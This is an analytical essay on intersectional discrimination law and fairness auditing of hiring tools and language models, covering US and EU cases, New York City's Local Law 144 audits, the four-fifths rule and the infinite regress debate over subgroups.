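Treating the subgroup fairly on average would not fully protect the employer either. The Tenth Circuit followed *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court told judges to focus on individuals rather than groups. A woman can therefore win by showing that the employer would have kept her if she had been a man, even if it treated other older women well. Subgroup statistics can support her argument, but she doesn't have to prove a disparity across the whole subgroup.

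### Totals missing from the evidence

In *McCreight v. AuburnBank* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit also treated a claim by older women as a sex discrimination claim, with age defining the subgroup. The court disagreed with part of the Tenth Circuit's reasoning, which relied on research about stereotypes, including a study of 40,000 job applications that found stronger evidence of age discrimination against older women than against older men. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that stereotypes may explain why an employer targets older women, but the treatment is illegal because it differs by sex.

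The bank fired Julia McCreight, a mortgage loan originator in her sixties, after a costly error. By her account, her manager had dismissed four women over 40 and transferred two women within two years, but had not dismissed or transferred any men. The court found this insufficient because nobody had shown how many men and women worked in the department. She had figures for the loan originators, but they were only a small part of it. Four dismissals among 40 women would be much weaker evidence than four among five, and if the department had hardly any men, the absence of dismissed men would prove little.

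The judges also ruled against her for other reasons. For example, one of the men she compared herself to was a relatively new employee with no earlier disciplinary record. But the missing totals are the easiest of these problems for an analyst to prevent.

In a separate opinion, Judge Abudu pointed out that federal courts still disagree about what such plaintiffs must prove. The Second and Tenth Circuits have required them to compare themselves with people of the opposite sex who share the added trait. A Pennsylvania trial court allowed a woman with a disabled child to compare herself with a woman outside that subgroup. In 1971 the Seventh Circuit rejected an airline's argument that, because only women did the job, its ban on married stewardesses could not be sex discrimination.

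Preparing more than one comparison is therefore sensible. For Black women, the analyst can report the gap with Black men and the gap with white women separately, so that a court can use whichever comparison its precedents require.

### How often these plaintiffs win

Mayeri quotes the best-known estimate, from *Multiple Disadvantages* by Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues (2011), which found that plaintiffs with intersectional claims are "only half as likely to win" as other plaintiffs. The study used a representative sample of federal judicial opinions from 35 years of employment discrimination cases, so it covers only cases that produced an opinion. Kotkin cites earlier research finding that 80 to 90% of employment discrimination cases in federal court produce no published opinion.

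Kotkin's own sample is much smaller, with 26 decisions from two federal districts in New York, issued between June 2006 and June 2007. In each case the plaintiff alleged either race and sex discrimination or age and sex discrimination, and the employer had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Employers won completely in 22 cases and partly in three, a combined rate of 96%. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found a rate of 73% for employment discrimination cases in general, or 76% in the region that includes New York.

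Part of the difference comes from counting partial wins. An employer facing two claims has two chances to defeat at least one. If employers defeated each claim 73% of the time, and the results were independent, they would defeat at least one claim from 93% of plaintiffs who brought two.

Employers' complete wins are harder to explain this way. Under the same assumptions, employers would completely defeat 53% of these plaintiffs, but they actually defeated 85%. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 66% to 94%, so the sample suggests that these plaintiffs do worse but gives only a rough idea of how much.

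Kotkin also compares multiple-claim cases with employment cases in general, not with single-claim cases. In another study she cites, 89 of 154 employment cases in the same region had more than one claim. If the general rate of 73% includes a similar share, the difference between multiple-claim and single-claim cases could be larger than the one she reports.

### Why case selection matters

Many plaintiffs in Kotkin's sample may not have made a combined claim. "Race or sex, I don't know which" and "because I am a Black woman" both count as multiple claims, but only the second combines the two grounds.

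The complaint process encourages workers to list several grounds without specifying whether they combine. Before suing, a worker files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, often without a lawyer. On its intake form, the commission asked workers to tick every ground they believed was a reason for the employer's action, but gave them no way to show whether they meant the grounds as alternatives or as a combination. Lawyers also have a reason to tick several boxes, since a court may dismiss a claim that was not in the charge. The commission received 113 claims for every 100 charges in 1993 and 123 in 2006.

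Plaintiffs with multiple claims could lose more often even if judges treated everyone identically. This would happen if workers with clear evidence of sex discrimination claimed only that ground, while workers with little evidence of any discrimination claimed three. It could also happen if employers settled the strongest combined claims especially often, because the ones that reached a judge would then be unusually weak. No one can tell from the win rates alone whether employers do this.

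But selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Best and colleagues also found that nonwhite women were less likely to win than any other demographic group, a comparison that doesn't depend on which grounds a plaintiff claimed. The difference could still reflect other differences between the cases, such as access to good lawyers. Kotkin adds that many judges assess the evidence on race and then on sex, without considering the two together, as the trial court did in *Jefferies*.

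She also notes that, in practice, a more specific identity leaves fewer people to serve as comparisons. She recommends that courts accept evidence about a wider range of people and research on stereotypes about the particular subgroup. The second *Lam* appeal shows that this can work, but it is one of very few successes she found.

Some courts have tried to make plaintiffs clarify their claims. In *Harrington v. Cleburne County Board of Education*, an Alabama trial judge required a plaintiff who alleged several grounds to drop all but one, argue a combined theory, or accept separate trials. In 2001 the Eleventh Circuit removed some of the order's harsher terms but allowed the judge to make the plaintiff choose between a combined theory and separate trials. Before calculating anything, an analyst should ask whether the grounds are claimed as alternatives, which call for single-axis comparisons,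 or in combination, which calls for a subgroup comparison.

### The European Union

The EU Court of Justice took a much narrower view in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016, case C-443/15). David Parris's pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension to his partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60. Parris was gay, and Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when he was 64, so no gay man of his age could have met the condition through an Irish partnership.

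The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation and none by age. It then held that the two grounds combined could not establish discrimination if neither did so alone. A strict reading of that rule would also clear the gerrymandered classifier. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser, had urged it to recognise the combined effect.

The EU has since changed its law on pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another ground that EU equality law protects, such as ethnic origin, age or disability. According to its preamble, courts should be able to consider the combination when they choose a comparator or set compensation. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law.

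The definition always includes sex, so it would not have helped Parris, whose claim combined age and sexual orientation. It also does not require employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. A worker may therefore have the right to allege a combined pay gap even when her employer has no figures that could show one. Two 2024 directives on national equality bodies also refer to intersectional discrimination, but they concern how those bodies work and do not create a new kind of claim.

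### Section 14 of the UK Equality Act

The British Parliament chose a limit of two traits, as Judge Hogan had. Section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 would allow a claim that combines any two of seven characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. That makes 21 possible pairs. A disabled Black woman could combine race and sex, for example, but could not add disability to the same combined claim.

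Section 14 also differs from *Frappied* in comparing the claimant with someone who shares neither characteristic, so a Black woman would compare her treatment with that of a white man. In the opening hiring table, this is the gap between 35% and 60%. She would not have to prove race or sex discrimination separately, but she would still have to show that the combination was the reason for her treatment.

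Section 14 covers only direct discrimination. It would not cover a neutral hiring tool that disadvantages Black women more than other applicants, which British law treats as indirect discrimination. The government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force, and it had still not taken effect in 2025, when a later government asked for evidence on strengthening protection against combined discrimination.

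## Audit rules that fix the axes in advance

A court considers whichever combination of traits a plaintiff raises, but a law that requires routine audits has to name the comparisons before anyone complains, for tools its drafters have never seen. One such law is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

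### What New York City requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The auditor separately compares 2 sexes, 7 racial or ethnic groups, and the 14 subgroups that combine them. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each of these 23 categories, then divides it by the highest rate in the same comparison to get an impact ratio.

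The rule compares women's selection rate with that of the more often selected sex, but compares Black women's rate with that of the most often selected of the 14 subgroups. For tools that score people without selecting them, it replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the whole sample's median. An employer that interviews only the top fifth may therefore publish ratios based on who scored in the top half.

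After employers and others commented on earlier drafts, the city let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's worked example of 2,571 applicants, three subgroups are that small.

| Subgroup | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (most selected) | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 1.000 |
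| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 0.789 |

The example keeps all three. The lowest of the 14 ratios, 0.789, is for the smallest subgroup, which has 17 women. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

The example also contains a mistake. It gives a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic applicants, but 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. A group's rate can't lie outside the range of its subgroups' rates, so comparing these rates is a quick way to catch errors in a published audit.

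### The 2% option with 10,000 applicants

In the running example, about 50 of the 10,000 applicants (0.5%) are Native American women, so the auditor could leave them out of the subgroup ratios. The auditor could also leave all 100 Native American applicants out of the race ratios, since they make up only 1% of applicants.

The published summary must still give the number of these women, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding them. If the tool selected 5 of the 50 women (10%) and 22% of the most selected subgroup, a reader could divide the first rate by the second to get the missing ratio, about 0.45.

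The option affects subgroups more than groups. In the city's example, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants are 4.6% of all applicants, but the women among them are only 1.2% of all applicants.

A percentage is also a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. A vendor that pools a million applications could exclude a subgroup of 19,999 people, even though that is enough for a very precise estimate. In another example in the rule, only 168 people apply, so a subgroup of four men makes up 2.4% of the data and must be included. Three of the four score above the median, which ties their subgroup for the highest rate, and the audit then compares every other subgroup with that rate. A minimum number of people, with a confidence interval beside each ratio, would work better in both cases.

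### The four-fifths rule

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the published results, points out that Local Law 144 doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach. Most readers compare the ratios with 0.8, a figure from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. They then expect the employer to show that the selection procedure validly measures something the job requires.

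The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. In that case an employer can look at a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere.

The agencies illustrated this in official questions and answers in 1979. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), which gives a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies said they would not assume adverse impact from such figures alone.

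The Guidelines also have a 2% threshold, but they measure it differently from the city. They call for yearly checks on each racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's relevant workforce. If Native Americans were 1% of a firm's applicants but 5% of the local labour force, the Guidelines would call for a check that the city's rule would let an auditor skip.

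The largest difference concerns subgroups. The 1979 answers say that employers need not compare them, because a procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a combination. They add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may still suggest discrimination. The gerrymandered classifier is an extreme counterexample, but ordinary hiring rates can also produce one. Suppose a firm hires 60% of white men, 52% of white women, 52% of Black men and 44% of Black women, from subgroups of equal size. The ratio is 48/56, or 0.86, for both women and Black applicants, so the firm passes on both axes. The ratio for Black women is 44/60, or 0.73, which would fail, even though the race and sex gaps simply add together, with no interaction.

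Checking every subgroup against 0.8 can produce false alarms because the cutoff is the same for small and large samples. If the hiring tool's true selection rate is 20% for everyone, the observed rate for 50 Native American women will fall below 16%, four-fifths of 20%, in about 19% of samples. For a subgroup of 15 people, this will happen in about 40% of samples. The employer's two smallest racial groups have 100 and 30 people. If each is half women and everyone has the same 20% true selection rate, at least one of the four resulting subgroups will appear to fail the four-fifths rule 76% of the time.

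The city's 2% option would let the auditor remove all four of those false alarms, but also alarms about real disparities. If the tool halved the selection rate for Native American women, their ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 88% of samples, although a significance test would detect the disparity only 43% of the time. An auditor can treat a low ratio in a small subgroup as a reason to look more closely at those applications, without calling it a finding.

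### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combined categories, and none from sex alone.

That pattern doesn't show that these tools discriminate more by race than by sex, since a comparison of 14 subgroups has many more chances to produce a low ratio than a comparison of two sexes. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios covered by an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), were above 0.8. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

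In the earlier study, 20% of the ratios lacked some information, mostly for small Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors frequently used the 2% option to omit these groups.

Missing answers about race and sex were an even larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given this information, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the ones who had. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest rates a group could have if all *x* applicants with missing information belonged to it:

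selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*).

The city's worked example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Native American women, the rate for that group, which has 17 known members, could be anywhere from 3% (7/267) to 96% (257/267). Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if each group in turn was assumed to include all the unknown applicants. This assumption is deliberately extreme, because those applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that they had the same make-up as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

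The auditors also made choices that the rule was supposed to settle. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if every category is compared with the one that has the highest selection rate. Auditors had used different rules for which categories could serve as the comparison. For example, some left out a small category that had the highest rate.

The employer's own applicants may make up only part of the audit data, or none of it. The rule lets employers pool their records and auditors use "test data" when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant bias audit". It doesn't define that phrase, and statistical significance is a property of a particular result, not a whole audit. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results can't show how the tool scores people.

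### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relies on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

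The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these audits for employers. The city declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. That is a serious gap because rejected applicants are unlikely to know that an audit is missing or wrong.

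The promised changes concern enforcement, and the required categories appear unchanged. The adopted text on the city's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, is the version that took effect on July 5, 2023. In *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026), the New York City Public Advocate describes the law as the first of its kind in the country and calls for further rules on AI.

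### Disparate impact in US federal policy since April 2025

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give such enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

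The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026). It argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued, and that the Constitution bars the government from applying that pressure. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

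The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination. Courts would presume that a hiring test is related to the job. A plaintiff would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

According to the opinion, "virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact" on some protected group, so employers must constantly think about race. With 23 categories and a fixed cutoff of 0.8, chance alone would produce much apparent impact. However, that is a reason to require larger samples or significance tests, and the Guidelines already discount gaps based on small numbers.

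The opinion doesn't bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former federal officials have criticised the opinion for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and for ignoring how the majority reconciled disparate treatment and disparate impact claims.

Subgroup figures would remain useful even if courts adopted the department's view, because the opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion also does not affect disparate impact claims under the separate age discrimination statute. But *Ricci* creates a risk for an employer that changes individual results after seeing an audit. It is safer to look for the feature of the tool that causes a gap, such as an unnecessary timed test, and change it for everyone before the next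 round of hiring.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines and has sent its plan to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. According to the National Law Review, the federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the EEOC did not expect the rescission to change how other agencies use the Guidelines. The federal personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis dates that change to July 31, 2026, and expects it to have little practical effect on private employers.

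New York City's list could be affected too, because the city defines its categories as those that employers are required to report on a federal form, the EEO-1. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end that requirement. If it ends, a literal reading of the city's definition might leave no categories to audit. The city could prevent this by writing the categories into its own law.

The form has also changed while the city's rule stayed the same. According to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026), the EEOC added "Middle Eastern or North African" as a response option in 2024 and removed the option of reporting non-binary employees in 2025. If the city treated the new option as a separate category, the number of subgroups would rise from 14 to 16.

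Commissioner Kotagal objected to the proposal, arguing that employers would still need demographic data for disparate impact analyses and state laws, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, responded by citing the Justice Department's opinion.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a search for bias in high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, but doesn't say which groups to compare. Under Article 10, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must check the training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must also take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, and must suit the place and setting where the system will be used.

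The Act sets no fairness metric and no minimum subgroup size. This approach is closer than New York's fixed list to Wang's choice of axes by context, though it gives an outsider less to check. The reference to prohibited discrimination indirectly brings in a list, because EU employment law covers sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Even with only two groups on each of these six axes, there are 64 full combinations, and 728 groups and subgroups when those defined by fewer axes are included.

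For most of these comparisons, a provider needs data that EU privacy law treats as sensitive. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six axes, only sex and age requires none of these four kinds of data.

Article 10(5) of the Act creates an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

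- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- Other parties don't receive the data or have access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
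- The provider records why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

Two of these conditions make small subgroups harder to study. The ban on sharing may prevent outside auditors from seeing the data and providers from pooling theirs. The duty to delete data limits how large a sample a provider can build up over several years.

As adopted in 2024, the exception doesn't cover an employer that only uses a tool. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, that would extend it to users and to systems outside the high-risk class. An employer should check the amended text before relying on the exception.

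The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to those dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

### Where a fixed list falls short

A fixed list prevents a vendor from choosing the axes after seeing the results. New York's list is also short enough that most large employers could test much of it. But the city wrote it as a minimum, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit went no further, with hardly any covering age or disability.

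A legal list can also omit a trait that matters to some applicants. The city's rule places Dalit applicants and applicants from dominant castes in the same "Asian" category. Suppose a tool selects 22% of 500 applicants from dominant castes, 10% of 100 Dalit applicants, and 20% of everyone else. The published rate for the 600 "Asian" applicants would also be 20%, so the audit would show no difference. The list has no category for class either, so an audit could miss that a tool favours graduates of expensive schools.

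Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover more protected traits and their combinations, but a longer list brings back the problem of too many subgroups. Adding age and disability to the city's list, with two groups for each, would raise the number of subgroups from 14 to 56 and the number of required ratios from 23 to 215. A law with a longer list would also need to specify which combinations to test and which only to describe.

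The law sometimes bars employers from collecting the data. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US employer generally can't ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, with exceptions such as the voluntary forms that federal contractors use, but an audit of a tool that screens applicants needs the information before then. France restricts data on race and ethnic origin even more strictly. Its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on race or ethnic origin.

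An auditor in that position should list the comparison as untested and give the legal reason. The auditor may still be able to test the tool with pairs of invented applications that are identical except for a sign of the trait, such as membership of a disability organisation. This can show whether the tool reacts to that sign without anyone asking real applicants about the trait.

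## What happens when no use is specified

New York's list stops at 14 race-and-sex subgroups because the city borrowed its categories from a federal form. It could also divide Black women by disability, and disabled Black women by class. An auditor examining a particular tool can usually give some reason to stop dividing, but stopping is much harder to justify when no use is specified. Some critics of intersectionality think the dividing can't end until only individuals remain.

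### The regress, step by step

The legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich named this the infinite regress problem in a 2002 article, *Subordination and Symbiosis*. The argument goes like this:

1. A claim about women misleads if it fits only some of them, as when people describe sexism entirely in terms of white women's lives.
2. Black women and white women experience sexism differently, so an honest analyst should make separate claims about each.
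3. Rich and poor Black women also differ, so claims about Black women mislead for the same reason.
4. Religion, sexuality, disability and age divide poor Black women in turn, and some further trait will divide any subgroup of two or more people.
5. The only category that misleads nobody is therefore the individual.

Ehrenreich's concern was political: if only individuals remain, nobody can say that a hierarchy harms a group, which is what intersectionality set out to say. *After Intersectionality* (Chang and Culp, 2002) quotes the regress as one of four problems she described. Another was that subgroups' interests may conflict, a problem auditors also face when a tool allocates a fixed number of interviews.

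The subdivision may not stop at individuals. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva imagine a woman called Reema, whose interests and experiences change when she loses her job, grows old, or is the only member of her group in a room. By the logic of step 3, general claims about Reema are misleading too.

They also show how a defendant could use the argument in court. Suppose twelve Asian American women sue over race-based sexual harassment. The defendant replies that some have Vietnamese heritage and others Chinese, some are middle-class and others working-class, and some are queer and others straight. If every such difference changes the nature of the discrimination, no two of the women suffered the same kind, and they can't sue as a group. This reasoning could leave no protected classes at all, whereas the judge in *DeGraffenreid* feared that intersectional claims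 would create too many.

Fairness metrics usually require every group's selection rate to be close to the overall rate. If any set of people can count as a group, then each applicant is a group of one, with a selection rate of 100% if selected and 0% if rejected. For a tool that selects 20% of applicants, those rates differ from the overall rate by 80 and 20 percentage points. With any reasonable tolerance, only a tool that selected everybody or nobody would pass.

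An analyst could instead compare each person's *chance* of selection. A lottery would pass this test, but it selects people without regard to their qualifications. Kong adds that it is unclear how parity between individuals, which is defined without reference to race or gender, would address bias against women of colour in particular.

### What the argument assumes

Step 4 is true, since people always differ somehow. But the move to step 5 wrongly assumes that every difference matters to the claim. A selection rate of 40% for women is an average, so it remains correct even if the rate for Black women is 35%. It is incomplete, though, and an analyst has to examine a further split to find out whether it reveals anything important.

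Gasdaglis and Madva describe a 2014 experiment by the sociologist David Pedulla, in which people recommended starting salaries for an assistant manager at a shop. They recommended less for a straight Black man or a gay white man than for a straight white man, but they did not recommend less for a gay Black man. Nobody could have predicted this by adding up disadvantages or thinking about the categories.

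Gasdaglis and Madva build their reply on this, arguing that the regress threatens intersectionality only as a general theory that social categories always and everywhere shape one another. They propose treating intersectionality as a *regulative ideal*, Kant's term for a principle that directs inquiry without asserting what the inquiry will find. For example, a biologist can routinely look for subspecies without believing that every species has them.

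In their version, investigators should treat social categories "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing", and should do so to reveal and resist injustice. The "as if" means that investigators should keep looking for further interactions without claiming that all of them exist. The twelve plaintiffs, for example, may differ in many ways and still have suffered the same harassment.

Under this ideal, investigators should also look for what groups have in common, so they sometimes join groups as well as split them. For instance, building design and social stigma can keep both pregnant and disabled people out of workplaces.

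I take this to defeat the claim that intersectionality dissolves all groups.

 It is less help to an auditor who can afford twelve tests, because an instruction to keep looking doesn't say which twelve to run.

Kong (2022), in *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory*, answers the regress differently. She argues that its proponents picture identities as fixed, like beads on a string, so that each added identity divides a group further. But what it means to be Asian in the United States changes with circumstances, such as the rise in anti-Asian racism during the Covid-19 pandemic or Asian women's solidarity with Black feminists. This is a good objection to the regress as an account of people's lives, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because the race column in a spreadsheet contains exactly the fixed categories Kong objects to and the auditor still has to decide how many columns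 to combine.

### Kong's dilemma

In her paper on "intersectionally fair" algorithms, Kong poses a dilemma for anyone who defines fairness as equal rates across subgroups. They can compare every subgroup and face the regress, or compare only some and make a choice that critics can call arbitrary. Kong describes the second outcome as a return to fairness gerrymandering, because an arbitrary list can hide unfairness to anyone it leaves out.

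Her example is a hiring tool trained on 25 years of a company's job applications. The tool predicts which applicants will succeed, defined as staying at least four years and winning at least one promotion. The company hardly ever promoted Asian women, and many left, so the tool learns to favour white men. The obvious remedy is to equalise selection rates across combinations of race and gender.

Now suppose the past employees also included two groups of Asian men. Most of those with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities succeeded, but few of the US citizens with degrees from West Coast universities did. The tool will learn to prefer the first group, just as it learned to prefer white men to Asian women. Kong asks whether the second group also needs protection, or whether its low success rate is a coincidence.

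One way to stop the splitting is to use only legally protected traits. Kong objects that legal lists omit people who need protection but don't have it yet, and notes that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new. The lists also vary between countries. According to Wang, India's covers caste but lacks specific safeguards for age, South Africa's covers HIV status, and New Zealand's covers political opinion.

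Another way to choose subgroups is to compare only those with enough data, as Kearns and colleagues do. Kong replies that a subgroup may be small in the data because of oppression. A rule that drops small subgroups would then drop some of the people the analysis most needs to include.

Sometimes the data have no category that fits a person. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary writer on design, who describes going through airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and the scanner flags parts of Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous whichever button the operator chooses. Because the system doesn't record "nonbinary", no test can show whether that category is statistically relevant in it.

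These are strong objections to treating either rule as sufficient. Kong concludes more broadly that any line between relevant and irrelevant subgroups "is susceptible to criticism that it is arbitrary". That is true, but there can still be good reasons for drawing the line in a particular place.

Her own example shows how an analyst might find some. The two kinds of Asian men differ in visa status and university, so the analyst would first need figures for visa holders from West Coast universities and citizens from East Coast universities to see which trait matters. The analyst would then check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, and whether managers had favoured graduates of particular universities. Even if the pattern is a coincidence, the tool will turn away good applicants because of it. The company can fix that without first deciding whether West Coast graduates are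 an oppressed group.

### Whether context answers the charge

Wang answers that the regress becomes serious "only in the abstract". In the abstract, nothing distinguishes visa status from eye colour, so every trait is equally worth considering. A real use comes with a decision, a population, a history and some plausible ways for the system to cause harm. The analyst can ask what different treatment or different harm each proposed split might reveal. When nobody can suggest one, the splitting stops, even though the people in each subgroup still differ in countless ways.

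Wang calls domain expertise a useful guide that is "still not definitive", so she doesn't have to prove that this stopping point is the only correct one. An analyst who learns of a new reason to split the groups further can always do so.

Whether a trait is an advantage or a disadvantage can depend on context. Chang and Culp discuss Emmett Till, a Black boy whom two white men murdered in 1955 after he allegedly whistled at a white woman. Being male added to the danger in that setting, though people usually count it as an advantage. Chang and Culp think a Black girl would probably not have met the same violence. A universal ranking of advantaged and disadvantaged traits would be wrong in this case.

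But somebody has to define the context. The airport scanner had a clear use, finding objects hidden under clothing, and its designers described that use in a way that allowed for two kinds of body. Specifying the use did not remove the arbitrary choice, because the manufacturer had already made it before any auditor arrived.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, also see no clear point at which to stop adding subgroups. In their example, a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation produces 2,520 subgroups. They recommend a narrow definition of fairness for each problem, with a historical justification, and think it should take account of the incentives and power of whoever creates the algorithm. Considering incentives is realistic about companies, but a vendor could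 use it to excuse leaving out any comparison that might prove expensive.

Expertise can also have gaps. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine a conscientious scholar who spends a career studying how whiteness differs between America, Australia and Europe, and then within Europe, but never asks whether it gives men and women different privileges. More expertise of the same kind would not help. They recommend what the legal scholar Mari Matsuda calls asking "the other question". When something looks racist, she asks where the sexism is in it, and when something looks sexist, she asks about heterosexism. An auditor can ask such questions about each axis on a draft list in an afternoon.

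An analyst who uses context to choose subgroups therefore has reasons for the choice, but those reasons may still reflect the interests or blind spots of the people who gave them. Using every available column wouldn't avoid this problem, because somebody decided which columns to record. The advantage of a tailored list is that outsiders can dispute the reasons for it if the auditor publishes them.

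### Language models without a fixed use

A general-purpose language model is the hardest practical case for Wang's approach. The same model may tutor a child, summarise a medical record and rank job applicants, and its developer can't know every use in advance. Evaluators have often responded by testing as many groups as possible.

One example is the benchmark Wang criticises, which has more than 450,000 prompts. Its roughly 600 demographic terms and 26 templates give only 15,600 sentences, so the builders must have combined each sentence with about 29 further terms. Each demographic term then appears in roughly 750 prompts, but these all come from the same 26 templates, so they provide much less information than 750 independent observations would.

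Extending this to intersections would be easy but not very useful. The 600 terms form 179,700 pairs, which would produce about 135 million prompts with the same templates and further terms. Even if the model treated everyone alike, testing each pair at the 5% level would make almost 9,000 pairs look unfair by chance.

Small subgroups are less of an obstacle when no use is specified. An employer can't create more disabled Native American applicants, but an evaluator can write as many prompts about them as the budget allows. The hard part is deciding which results are meaningful.

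Wang objects that multiplying groups by templates assumes that the same sentence does the same harm to every group. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a subtle insult because it implies surprise, but the same word is unlikely to insult most other groups. The stereotype that Asian people are good at maths can harm them, but the same claim about women does not cause that harm. Some harms have no counterpart on other axes. An evaluator can usefully test how a chatbot responds when a user discloses their gender identity, but a parallel test for age would make little sense.

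She also cites some supporting studies of hate speech detection, in which methods built for a particular axis or group outperformed generic ones because hateful language differs by target.

Still, Wang grants that generic methods have benefits. Adding a label for disability to an existing test takes little work, and it may reveal harm to people for whom nobody would have built a separate test. A very large benchmark can be a reasonable way to look for problems, as long as nobody treats its overall score as a measure of the model's fairness.

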